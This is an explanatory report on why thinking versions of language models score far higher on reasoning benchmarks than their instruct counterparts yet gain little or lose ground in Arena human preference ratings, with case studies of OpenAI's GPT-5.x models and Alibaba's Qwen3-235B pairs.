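# Thinking and instruct versions of the same language models: why higher reasoning scores may not bring higher human preference ratings

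## How thinking and instruct versions differ, and how each is scored

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Since late 2024, many developers have offered both a thinking version of a model, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and an instruct version, which answers directly. The two often share a family name and appear in the same menu, where users choose between them based on speed, cost and the difficulty of their question.

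Most comparisons of thinking and instruct versions use reasoning benchmarks or preference arenas. A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of hard questions with checkable answers, such as AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, or GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In a preference arena, people enter their own prompts, read two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The largest is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Thinking versions usually win by a wide margin on the benchmarks, but the margin in arena votes is often small, and sometimes the instruct version leads.

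### Two kinds of training

Both versions start from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from a very large corpus. This model makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with another question instead of answering it.

To make an instruct variant, the developer first trains the model on examples of requests with good replies (instruction tuning), then trains it on preferences. In preference training, people, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model to predict which answer they will pick. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning pairwise choices into strength scores. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that Arena's leaderboard uses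 it too. Preference training therefore optimises an instruct variant for something very close to what an arena later measures.

A thinking variant learns to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the key or, for code, runs the tests. Training then makes the token sequences in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. In the simplest form of the method, the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads. Long attempts that try a second route or check a calculation succeed more often, so the model learns to write them. Developers usually add instruction tuning and preference training as well, so thinking and instruct variants differ partly in how much emphasis each kind of training gets.

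An instruct variant starts answering almost at once, while a thinking variant reasons first, so the user has to wait. Some products hide this reasoning, and others display it or a summary of it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, some models kept their reasoning in a hidden channel and returned only a short final answer. But several models listed as capable of reasoning returned no hidden reasoning under a plain request. An instruct variant has no separate reasoning stage, but it can still reason by writing out its steps in the answer.

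Thinking variants sometimes do little reasoning. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of conversations about suicidal thoughts, logged how many reasoning tokens current chatbots used at default settings. GPT-6 Sol reasoned before every reply, with a median of 83 tokens, about a paragraph. Kimi K3 reasoned before only 38% of its replies, but used a median of 1,187 tokens when it did. These figures cover one kind of conversation, and a competition problem would take far more tokens, but they suggest that the two versions of a model behave almost alike on some ordinary prompts.

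### Three kinds of pair

Comparisons between "the thinking one" and "the normal one" come in three kinds, and they differ a good deal in what they can prove.

A sibling pair is two products under one family name whose training differs in ways the developer has not disclosed. OpenAI's chat and reasoning models are the usual example. If voters prefer one sibling, that is evidence about the products but weak evidence about thinking, because the two may also differ in data, model size or answer style.

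In a same-base pair, a developer starts with one pretrained model and trains two versions of it separately, as Alibaba did with the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-235B. The two versions share the same pretraining but differ in their later training and in whether they think before answering. Comparing their scores cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

A same-weights pair is one trained model run with thinking on and with thinking off. Only this kind of pair isolates the effect of thinking at the time of answering. In an announcement excerpted by the developer Simon Willison in April 2025, Google described Gemini 2.5 Flash as its first "fully hybrid" reasoning model, with a switch to turn thinking on or off and a budget to limit it. Several Claude models also work this way, so Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) treats Claude with and without thinking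 as one language model given different amounts of computation.

However, a model with thinking switched off has still been trained to reason, and some of what it learned may show in its direct answers. A same-weights comparison therefore measures what thinking adds to that model, but not what the model would have been like without reasoning training. A small gap in preference ratings between the two modes might mean that voters care little for the benefits of thinking, or that the direct mode already has many of them.

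Two features of Arena complicate the comparison. Its leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a model's provider choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text, so two modes of one model may run under different instructions. Pairs of entries that simply have thinking on or off are also becoming less common. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has entries for Claude Opus 4.8 with and without thinking in June 2026, but by the autumn many new entries were instead labeled with a level of reasoning effort, such as "high" or "max". Two effort levels of one model still share the same weights, but comparing them tests more thinking against less rather than thinking against answering directly.

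### Scoring a reasoning benchmark

The basic score is accuracy, the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly. A program can usually mark the answers, since they are numbers, multiple-choice letters or code that can be run against tests.

Models answer with some randomness, so scores vary between runs, especially on short tests. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Evaluators therefore run the test repeatedly and average the scores. *When to Think, When to Speak* (2026) reports the average over 16 independent attempts at every AIME problem. For LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it reports the pass rate on a single attempt (pass@1). Some developers instead score the most common answer across many attempts, which is a different measure and usually gives a higher result.

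The token budget is easier to overlook. Providers cap how many tokens a model may produce in one response, and reasoning counts towards the cap. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the cap returns no visible text. In the study of conversations about suicidal thoughts, the cap was 5,000 tokens and 407 replies came back blank. Of these, 363 had reached the cap, and 351 of those 363 came from a single model, GLM 5.3. An evaluator has to mark a blank reply as wrong or discard it. A tight budget therefore puts the thinking variant at a disadvantage, and its accuracy figure means little without the token budget and effort setting used.

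### One vote on Arena

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the platform and its voting scheme. A visitor types a prompt, and Arena draws two models, at least one of which is publicly available, and shows their answers side by side without names. The names appear only after the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are known do not count towards the rankings, and Arena draws a new pair of models after every vote.

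Arena then discards conversations in which the user tried to get a model to reveal its identity, keeps only some copies of frequently repeated identical prompts, and excludes voters with statistically anomalous patterns. It fits a single regression to the remaining votes, reweighting battles so that frequently drawn models do not dominate. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

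Arena's pages do not make clear whether voters see the reasoning or only the answer. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, says users will get both models' "generations", which could mean either. The FAQ, the changelog and the short outline in *How It Works* do not specify it. This gap in the evidence matters because visible reasoning might impress or bore a voter, whereas hidden reasoning can affect the vote only through the answer and the wait.

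Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, report that the French government's arena, compar:IA, shows a model's reasoning in a panel above the answer. It holds back both answers until both models have begun, so one model's slow start delays both answers. They also found that delays caused by congestion at a provider had no detectable effect on votes for the delayed answer, and their estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. The way an answer appeared had a much larger effect. Some answers had been stored and filled the screen in a fraction of a second. The same text won 29% of its decisive votes when it appeared at once, but 57% when it appeared gradually. A thinking variant's delay therefore probably does it no harm in such a vote, provided that the voter stays for the answer.

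Some voters will not wait for slow answers. In February 2026, Arena described an experimental Fast Mode to address this. While both answers are loading, a button may appear that swaps in faster models, and it disappears once text starts to stream. A swap takes the slow model out of the battle but does not count as a defeat, so it does not directly lower the model's rating. However, the model's remaining votes may come disproportionately from people who are willing to wait.

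### From votes to points, and from points to win rates

The Bradley-Terry model gives every model a single strength and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths. On the scale that arenas publish, which they borrow from the Elo ratings of chess, the formula for two models with ratings A and B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

The regression finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. A model rated 400 points above another has 10 to 1 odds of being preferred. Adding 50 points to every rating would not change any prediction, so the scale needs an arbitrary reference point. Scale AI, for example, fixes Llama 4 Maverick at 1000.

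| Lead in rating points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 50.9% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 24 | 53.4% |
| 105 | 64.7% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

For example, with a lead of 24 points, 24/400 is 0.06, 10 to the power 0.06 is 1.148, and 1.148/2.148 is 53.4%.

Two of these leads come from Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, which analyzes data from December 2025. The median thinking model was rated 15 points higher on expert prompts than on all prompts, and the median non-thinking model 9 points lower, a gap of 24. If two such models had equal ratings on all prompts, the thinking model would win about 53% of votes on expert prompts. The 105-point lead is that of Claude Opus 4.5 (1545) over Grok 4.1 (1440), a model from a different company, on expert prompts. On all prompts, Grok was 5 points ahead. A 6-point lead is too small to notice in use and takes many votes to establish. With 1,000 votes against equal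 opponents, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about ±3 percentage points, or about ±22 rating points.

The conversion from rating gap to win rate is slightly off for versions of the same model. Such versions tend to differ in a few details, and voters who see a difference agree on it more than the ratings imply. In 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts, or 1.19 times with ties counted as half wins. These votes also ended in ties more often, 44% of the time against 35% for unrelated models. Using the 1.19 figure, a 24-point lead between two versions would mean a win rate of 54.1% instead of 53.4%, so the correction matters little at gaps this small. The votes predate the first thinking variants, and a smaller 2025 release points the same way but isn't conclusive.

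### Style control

Voters like long, well-formatted answers, and a rating built from raw votes rewards a model for producing them. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the platform, introduced a correction in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes it as a few extra terms in the same regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γ·z)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and a and b are the two strengths before conversion to points. z lists the stylistic differences between the two answers, and γ lists the weights that the regression estimates for them. Setting γ to zero gives the plain formula. The first version had four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as nearly equal, while 20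 against 40 does not.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between otherwise equal models, one normalised unit of extra length would raise the win rate from 50% to about 56%, or about 43 rating points. When the rating model included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

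Style control finds correlations, and LMSYS acknowledged that explaining the reasoning behind an answer may make it both longer and better. Style control would then remove some of the credit for a real improvement. This concern applies to thinking variants if their answers explain more. None of the four features measures delay. Scale AI does include loading time among its style terms, but this choice is disputed because delay is part of how a thinking variant works.

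Arena has since used the same method to correct for other biases, such as an advantage for the answer on the left. In August 2025, it omitted style terms from its search leaderboard by default. Two ratings are comparable only if both include the same corrections.

### Why 20 points are not 20 points

Benchmark accuracy is the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly according to an answer key, so it can't exceed 100. If a thinking model scores 80% and its instruct twin scores 60%, the thinking model leads by 20 accuracy points. That lead isn't comparable to a 20-point lead in human preference ratings, which measure how a model compares with other models on whatever prompts people happened to send and have no upper limit.

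A large gain in accuracy can add almost nothing to a model's rating merely because few prompts depend on it. Suppose voters sent only questions from the benchmark, always preferred a right answer to a wrong one, and split evenly when both answers were right or both were wrong. The better model would win 60% of the votes, a lead of about 70 rating points. If only one prompt in ten were of this kind and votes on the rest split evenly, the same model would win 51% of the votes and lead by about 7 points. This example is artificial, and whether the same thing happens on Arena is an empirical question.

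Comparing ratings from different dates can also mislead, because Arena has revised its methods. It changed its reweighting in July 2025 and its data pipeline in January 2026. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. These chats lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding. If thinking helps most on hard prompts, that change alone would raise the ratings of thinking versions relative to their instruct counterparts. Arena can also change which votes count for a single model, as it did in July 2026, when it restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards to votes cast from the start of that month.

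Arena voters also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. A lead between two models is therefore much safer evidence when it comes from votes cast in the same weeks than when it comes from ratings in different years.

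## OpenAI's chat and reasoning models, from o1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI has offered chat and reasoning models side by side since September 2024, so voters have been able to compare several generations. They rated the chat model clearly higher than the reasoning model for GPT-5.2. They rated GPT-5.4 higher at high reasoning effort than at its default setting, but by a smaller margin.

### o1-preview against GPT-4o

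OpenAI's first thinking variant was o1-preview, an early version of o1. The launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), compared both with GPT-4o, an existing chat model. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on a single attempt, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, o1-preview scored 73.3% and GPT-4o 50.6%. The gain was 30 percentage points in physics, 20 in chemistry and 4 in biology.

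OpenAI also had human trainers compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to challenging, open-ended prompts in a broad range of domains, and vote for the one they preferred. The trainers chose o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural language tasks. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they preferred GPT-4o for one of these tasks, "personal writing". OpenAI took the results to mean that o1-preview did not suit every use.

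This pattern is roughly what we would expect from the two kinds of training. The trainers favoured o1-preview in fields where an answer can be plainly wrong, and a model that checks its work makes fewer such mistakes. A personal letter has no single correct answer, which leaves less for long reasoning to correct.

Unlike an arena vote, the test used challenging prompts picked by OpenAI, which probably helped o1-preview, and the judges were OpenAI's own trainers rather than users with their own questions. The trainers also judged o1-preview, not o1, so their votes should not be paired with o1's 74.4% on AIME.

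Public votes soon showed a similar pattern. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Chatbot Arena had collected just under 3,000 votes each for o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Both models did especially well on mathematics, complex prompts and programming. With that many votes, the margin of error is about ±12 rating points, so these early results could establish a large lead but not a small one.

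### GPT-5.2: the chat model ahead

In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT as Instant, Thinking and a more expensive Pro version. In OpenAI's programming interface (API) for developers, Instant is called gpt-5.2-chat-latest and Thinking is called gpt-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). Willison was "a little confused" by the naming.

Arena uses the API names, and it has three relevant entries:

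- gpt-5.2-chat-latest, the chat model
- gpt-5.2-high, the thinking model at high reasoning effort
- gpt-5.2, the thinking model at its default setting, which the news site AIgazine classes as "no-reasoning"

On benchmarks, the thinking model was among the best of its time. OpenAI reported scores of 100% on AIME 2025 and 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, using the "xhigh" setting, which is above the "high" setting that Arena's voters saw. At high effort, GPT-5.2 scored 73 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. That tied it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of the release. OpenAI's announcement contains no such scores for Instant, which it describes as a "fast, capable workhorse" with a warm conversational tone and clear explanations.

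Voters preferred the chat model, which entered Arena's text leaderboard in fifth place in February 2026 with a rating of 1478, based on just over 2,300 votes. According to AIgazine, this was 40 points higher than the rating of the earlier GPT-5.2.

Two later snapshots, each with ratings from a single date, confirm a lead of about that size. The first is CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of Arena's top 30 from March 2026. The second is Arena's own table of 18 November 2026, whose entries this report matched by price, context window and number of votes.

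| Arena entry | March 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-chat-latest | 1482 ± 6 | 1476 ± 4 |
| gpt-5.2-high and gpt-5.2 | outside the top 30 (1447 or lower) | 1437 ± 4 and 1435 ± 3 |
| gpt-5.4-high | 1485 ± 9 | 1475 ± 4 |
| gpt-5.4 | 1463 ± 8 | 1465 ± 4 |

The chat model led both other GPT-5.2 entries by at least 35 points in March and by about 40 in November. A 40-point lead corresponds to winning 56% of votes, which is a modest advantage in any one conversation but a large one for two products with the same version number.

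### Why the lead is not evidence against thinking

The other two GPT-5.2 entries suggest that voters don't dislike what thinking does to an answer. Both entries use the same weights at different effort settings, and in November they were 2 points apart, well within the margin of error. If voters preferred answers written without long reasoning, plain gpt-5.2 should have shared the chat model's advantage, but it scored about 40 points below the chat model.

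This argument assumes AIgazine is right that the plain entry ran without reasoning. This is plausible, since OpenAI's API has an effort setting called "none". If the default setting did involve some reasoning, the comparison would be weaker.

The more likely explanation is that OpenAI trained the chat model differently. Instant and Thinking are sibling models, but outsiders can see several differences between them. Willison noted that the chat model accepts at most 128,000 tokens at once, while *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives 400,000 for the GPT-5.2 family. In OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations, Instant scored higher on mental health (0.995 against 0.915), while Thinking scored higher on self-harm (0.963 against 0.938).

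OpenAI also updates the chat model separately. Arena added gpt-5.2-high and gpt-5.2 in mid-December 2025. The chat entry it added on 21 February 2026 is dated 10 February in its name, so OpenAI had about two more months to revise it. Some of the 40 points may come from those revisions.

Revisions don't always raise the rating. The next chat model, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 1464 in CodeSOTA's March snapshot, 18 points below its predecessor, with a margin of error on the difference of about ±9. Its answers were also shorter on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, where they averaged 1,724 characters, about a fifth fewer than GPT-5.2 Instant's 2,145. Voters like longer answers, so this may explain part of the fall, although style control is meant to remove the effect of length. Researchers could check how much each chat model's position depends on style by using Arena's public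 leaderboard history, which includes text ratings with and without style control.

There is a similar case among the thinking models. GPT-5.2 Thinking outscored GPT-5.1 Thinking on AIME 2025 by 100% to 94%, and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, by 52.9% to 17.6%. Yet in March gpt-5.1-high was rated 1455 on Arena, at least 8 points above gpt-5.2-high. Thinking cannot explain this gap in ratings, because both models reason before answering.

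Voters had already favoured an OpenAI chat model before GPT-5.2, when GPT-5 Chat took first place in Scale AI's Showdown. These results suggest that conversational tuning can win more votes than a large advantage in reasoning, but they don't show that users prefer models that don't think.

### GPT-5.4: higher effort ahead

GPT-5.4 allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI never released a GPT-5.4 Instant. Arena's two text entries, gpt-5.4-high and gpt-5.4, are the same model at two reasoning effort settings, so separate conversational tuning cannot explain a gap between their scores.

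The high-effort entry, gpt-5.4-high, led gpt-5.4 by 22 points in the March 2026 snapshot, with about 5,000 votes for each and a margin of error on the gap of about ±12. *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), a copy of the Arena list by the bank MUFG, shows gpt-5.4-high sixth and gpt-5.4 sixteenth on 8 April. By November, with more than 64,000 votes for each, the lead was 10 points, with a margin of about ±6.

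A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, and a 10-point lead about 51%, so the advantage is real but very small. The apparent decline between March and November may be chance, since the two margins of error overlap. Still, the high-effort entry's lead did not grow, even though the converted chats that Arena has counted since May would be expected to help it.

CodeSOTA drew a stronger conclusion from the March data. It noted that six of the top 12 entries were thinking models and wrote that voters "consistently prefer" models that reason first. Counting entries near the top is a poor test of this, because a thinking entry may rank highly for reasons unrelated to thinking. OpenAI's entries also don't fit the claim. In March, gpt-5.2-chat-latest, a chat model from the previous winter, was only 3 points behind GPT-5.4 at high effort (gpt-5.4-high), and by November the two were level.

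Whether OpenAI's reasoning model clearly beat its chat model in March depends on the chat model chosen. GPT-5.4 at high effort was roughly tied with GPT-5.2 Instant but 21 points ahead of GPT-5.3 Instant, the more recent chat model.

### GPT-5.5 Instant is a reasoning model

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May. Arena added gpt-5.5-high to its text leaderboard on 27 April and gpt-5.5-instant in the second week of May. Despite their names, these are not the same model with thinking turned up or turned off.

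OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, treats Instant as a separate model and calls the other one "GPT-5.5 Thinking" to avoid confusion. It also states that OpenAI runs Instant at low reasoning effort. Instant therefore reasons, and Artificial Analysis classes it as a reasoning model. Because it is not strictly an instruct variant, a vote for it does not show a preference for answers produced without thinking.

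In the same document, OpenAI describes running Instant at xhigh effort on tests of cybersecurity skill, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, to find the limits of its abilities. Instant did about as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous generation, but still scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI attributed this to poor performance on long tasks. If the two GPT-5.5 models differed only in how long they reasoned, more effort should have closed the gap. The remaining gap is direct evidence that the models themselves differ, at least for this kind of work.

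General benchmarks show a wide gap too. Artificial Analysis had early access to GPT-5.5, tested it at five effort levels from no reasoning to xhigh, and placed it first on its Intelligence Index by 3 points (*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*, 2026). The model directory Design for Online lists index scores of 58.9 for GPT-5.5 at high effort (*GPT-5.5 (high)*, 2026) and 41.8 for Instant (*GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026)*, 2026). That 17-point gap reflects both lower effort and a different model.

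Comparing GPT-5.5 with reasoning on and off separates the two effects better, because the weights are the same. Design for Online's *GPT-5.5 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) gives the model without reasoning 48.6 for coding and 59.3 for agentic work, meaning tasks done over many steps with tools. At high effort, the model scored 58.5 and 76.4, so thinking added about 10 points in coding and 17 in agentic work.

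Most Arena conversations are not long agentic tasks, so these gains could easily have little effect on its text ratings. A fair test of whether reasoning affects those ratings would compare GPT-5.5 at high effort with the same model with reasoning off. A rating gap between gpt-5.5-high and gpt-5.5-instant, in either direction, would not settle that question.

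## Qwen3-235B: two models trained from one base

Qwen3-235B allows a closer comparison than OpenAI's sibling models. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released separate instruct and thinking versions, along with their weights and a long list of benchmark scores. Both versions share the same pretraining. The thinking version scores 22 percentage points higher than the instruct version on AIME 2025 but 22 rating points lower on Arena.

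### Why Alibaba split the model

Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and uses 22 billion of them for each token. The first version, from April 2025, was a hybrid that reasoned by default, but Willison described how users could switch the reasoning off with a "/no_think" command.

Alibaba removed the switch three months later. According to Willison's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*, it released Instruct-2507, which never writes a separate chain of reasoning, on 21 July. Thinking-2507, which always writes one, followed on 25 July. Alibaba split the smaller Qwen3-30B in the same way at the end of the month.

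In an announcement quoted by the cloud company Nebius (2025), the Qwen team said that after talking with the community, it had decided to train the two models separately "so we can get the best quality possible". In its documentation, Qwen also credits "insights from further research" but doesn't describe them there.

In March 2026, Junyang Lin, who used to lead the Qwen team, gave a fuller account in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Lin wrote that the team had wanted one model that adjusted its own thinking time, but the two modes needed very different training data and rewards. Developers typically reward an instruct model for short, direct, correctly formatted answers, and a thinking model for using more tokens on hard problems and trying alternative routes. Without careful data selection, a merged model tends to be mediocre in both modes. Many business customers also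 wanted cheap, fast answers for bulk work such as labeling and rewriting, and had little use for a thinking mode.

Both modes improved after Alibaba split the model, as they should have if Lin is right, but the improvement can't show how much the split itself helped. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the score without thinking rose from 12.2 to 54.3. Separating two styles of answering is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so the new training data probably differed in other ways too.

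### Benchmark scores for the two models

Alibaba published the scores on each model's card, the page that accompanies the downloadable weights. The company compares Instruct-2507 with other models that answer directly, such as GPT-4o and Kimi K2, and Thinking-2507 with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. The table below combines the two cards.

| Kind of task | Benchmark | Instruct-2507 | Thinking-2507 | Thinking's lead | Graded by |
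|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 70.3 | 92.3 | +22.0 | Answer key |
| Mathematics | HMMT 2025 | 55.4 | 83.9 | +28.5 | Answer key |
| Science | GPQA | 77.5 | 81.1 | +3.6 | Answer key |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v6 | 51.8 | 74.1 | +22.3 | Running the code |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 88.7 | 87.8 | −0.9 | Program |
| Instruction following | MultiIF | 77.5 | 80.6 | +3.1 | Program |
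| Writing | Creative Writing v3 | 87.5 | 86.1 | −1.4 | LLM judge |
| Writing | WritingBench | 85.2 | 88.3 | +3.1 | LLM judge |
| Mixed hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | +0.5 | LLM judge (GPT-4.1) |

Thinking-2507 scores more than 20 points higher than Instruct-2507 in both mathematics and competition-style coding. On AIME 2025, it solves about 28 of the 30 problems, while Instruct-2507 solves about 21. In science, Thinking-2507 leads by only 3.6 points.

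On the other tasks, the differences are small and neither model is consistently ahead. Instruct-2507 is slightly ahead on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. Thinking-2507 leads on MultiIF, which extends this kind of test to several languages and longer conversations. Long reasoning can make a model lose track of a simple instruction, but these two results don't clearly show this. Each model also leads on one of the two writing tests.

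The cards also report results on simulated customer service, where the model has to use tools and follow a company's rules. Instruct-2507 scored 3.5 and 2.7 points higher on the two retail tests, while Thinking-2507 scored 13.1 points higher on a telecom test.

Three of the scores in the table come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers in place of people. On Arena-Hard v2, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Alibaba used GPT-4.1 as the judge for both cards, and it rated the two Qwen models above the baseline about equally often. The cards do not name the judge for the writing tests. LLM judges have their own biases, so these scores cannot replace human votes.

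Both models reason in the benchmark comparison. For mathematics problems, Qwen recommends telling both to "reason step by step", which leads Instruct-2507 to write its working in the visible answer. But Qwen let Thinking-2507 produce up to 81,920 tokens on mathematics and coding tasks, five times the 16,384 it recommends for most Instruct-2507 queries.

The research group Epoch AI also ranks Thinking-2507 higher on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Jul 2025)* gives Thinking-2507 a score of 143, and its *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct (Jul 2025)* gives Instruct-2507 a score of 138. At release, those scores put Thinking-2507 7th and Instruct-2507 21st among 128 models. Alibaba's reported score of 41.8 for Instruct-2507 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, looks doubtful because Epoch AI lists 11% on ARC-AGI-1. Alibaba may have used an easier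 set of questions. The Thinking-2507 card has no ARC-AGI score, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison above.

### Instruct leads on Arena

Instruct-2507 entered Arena with a rating of 1433, according to GMT8 Press' *Qwen takes 3rd place globally* (2025). It ranked first in five categories, including mathematics and coding. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3 Undertakes Chatbot Arena Top 3* announced its third place overall, which came days after the launch. At that point, the instruct model was ahead of Grok 4, which reasons before it answers.

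In Arena's table of November 2026, Instruct-2507 was rated 1422 from 97,593 votes, and Thinking-2507 1400 from 8,809 votes. Both ratings come from this table because a fair comparison needs ratings from the same date. The ranking by model name from Arena (2026) was used to identify the two models' rows. The table below adds three categories from AITNT News (2026), which copied Arena's leaderboards.

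| Arena ratings | Date | Instruct-2507 | Thinking-2507 | Instruct's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | November 2026 | 1422 ± 3 | 1400 ± 7 | 22 ± 8 |
| Business | 21 April 2026 | 1418 ± 6 | 1412 ± 15 | 6 ± 16 |
| Entertainment, sports and media | 21 April 2026 | 1373 ± 5 | 1371 ± 15 | 2 ± 16 |
| Creative writing | 5 March 2026 | 1378 ± 7 | 1385 ± 18 | −7 ± 19 |

With a 22-point lead, Instruct-2507 would win about 53 votes in 100 in a direct contest (52 to 54 within the margin of error). Few users would notice such a difference, but it is clearly not zero, even though the other model is far better at mathematics.

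The category ratings are much less certain, because Thinking-2507 had only 1,100 to 1,500 votes in each. In the ratings copied by AITNT News, the two models are level in entertainment and Thinking-2507 is slightly ahead in creative writing, although Instruct-2507 scored higher on Creative Writing v3. Chance could explain either difference.

Thinking should help most in mathematics and coding. The first-place rankings that GMT8 Press reported in those categories show that voters preferred Instruct-2507 to the rivals it faced in its first days, when Thinking-2507 had only just come out. They can't show which of the two Qwen models voters would choose for a mathematics question.

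The vote counts are also very unequal, which is a reason for some caution. Arena either drew Instruct-2507 much more often or kept it in the pool for longer. If it stayed in the pool longer, many of the votes come from different months and perhaps from different kinds of prompt. Counting only the direct battles between the two models would avoid this problem.

### The smaller pairs and a vision pair

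Alibaba later released two more models as instruct and thinking pairs, and voters preferred the instruct version of both. The gap is widest for Qwen3-Next-80B, a smaller model that uses 3 billion parameters per token. In November 2026, Arena rated the instruct version 1399 ± 5 and the thinking version 1369 ± 6. That 30-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of votes.

The two versions of Qwen3-VL-235B, which also accepts images, were 18 points apart on the text leaderboard, at 1413 ± 7 and 1395 ± 7. In creative writing, the instruct versions of both models led by 22 points in March, although for Qwen3-VL the margin of error was larger than the lead.

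Qwen3-30B doesn't allow the same comparison, because Arena rates the instruct-only model described in Qwen's model card at 1382 ± 5 but doesn't rank the matching thinking model. Arena also rates the April hybrid of the same size, at 1327 ± 5, but the 55-point gap combines the effect of thinking with the effects of everything else Alibaba changed between the two releases.

The remaining evidence is an informal test in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, in which Willison (2025) asked both models to write code to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The thinking model appeared to consider carefully where each part should go, but produced a jumble in which the pelican looked like a grey snowman. Willison was surprised at how much worse it was than the instruct model's attempt. One drawing proves little, though it does show that a long plan doesn't guarantee a good result.

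### Thinking or training?

Comparing two models trained from the same base can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of different training. The 22-point gap would appear if voters dislike something that long reasoning does to an answer, or if they like the direct, neatly formatted style that Lin says developers reward in instruct models.

The April hybrid is a useful comparison because Arena rated the same weights with thinking on and with thinking off. The table below lists both entries with the July models, using benchmark scores from the model cards and Arena ratings from November 2026.

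| | April, thinking off | April, thinking on | Instruct-2507 | Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 81.5 | 70.3 | 92.3 |
| GPQA | 62.9 | 71.1 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| Arena rating | 1402 ± 5 | 1375 ± 5 | 1422 ± 3 | 1400 ± 7 |

Turning on thinking in the April model raised its AIME score by 57 points but lowered its Arena rating by 27 points. Voters already preferred the non-thinking mode, so the preference did not come from Alibaba's later training of separate thinking and instruct models.

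The July update then cut the AIME gap from 57 points to 22, mostly because the instruct model improved so much. The rating gap went from 27 points to 22, a change well within the margin of error. If voters were weighing better reasoning against some drawback of thinking, the thinking model should have fallen further behind when its reasoning advantage shrank so much. It did not, which suggests that competition mathematics has little to do with how people vote on these models.

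The LLM judges also disagreed with the voters about the April model. With thinking on, it scored 9.5 points higher on Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, and 4.2 points higher on Creative Writing v3. But in Arena's creative writing category, human voters rated it about 40 points lower with thinking on. The prompts differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer who relied on the LLM judges would have expected voters to prefer the model with thinking on.

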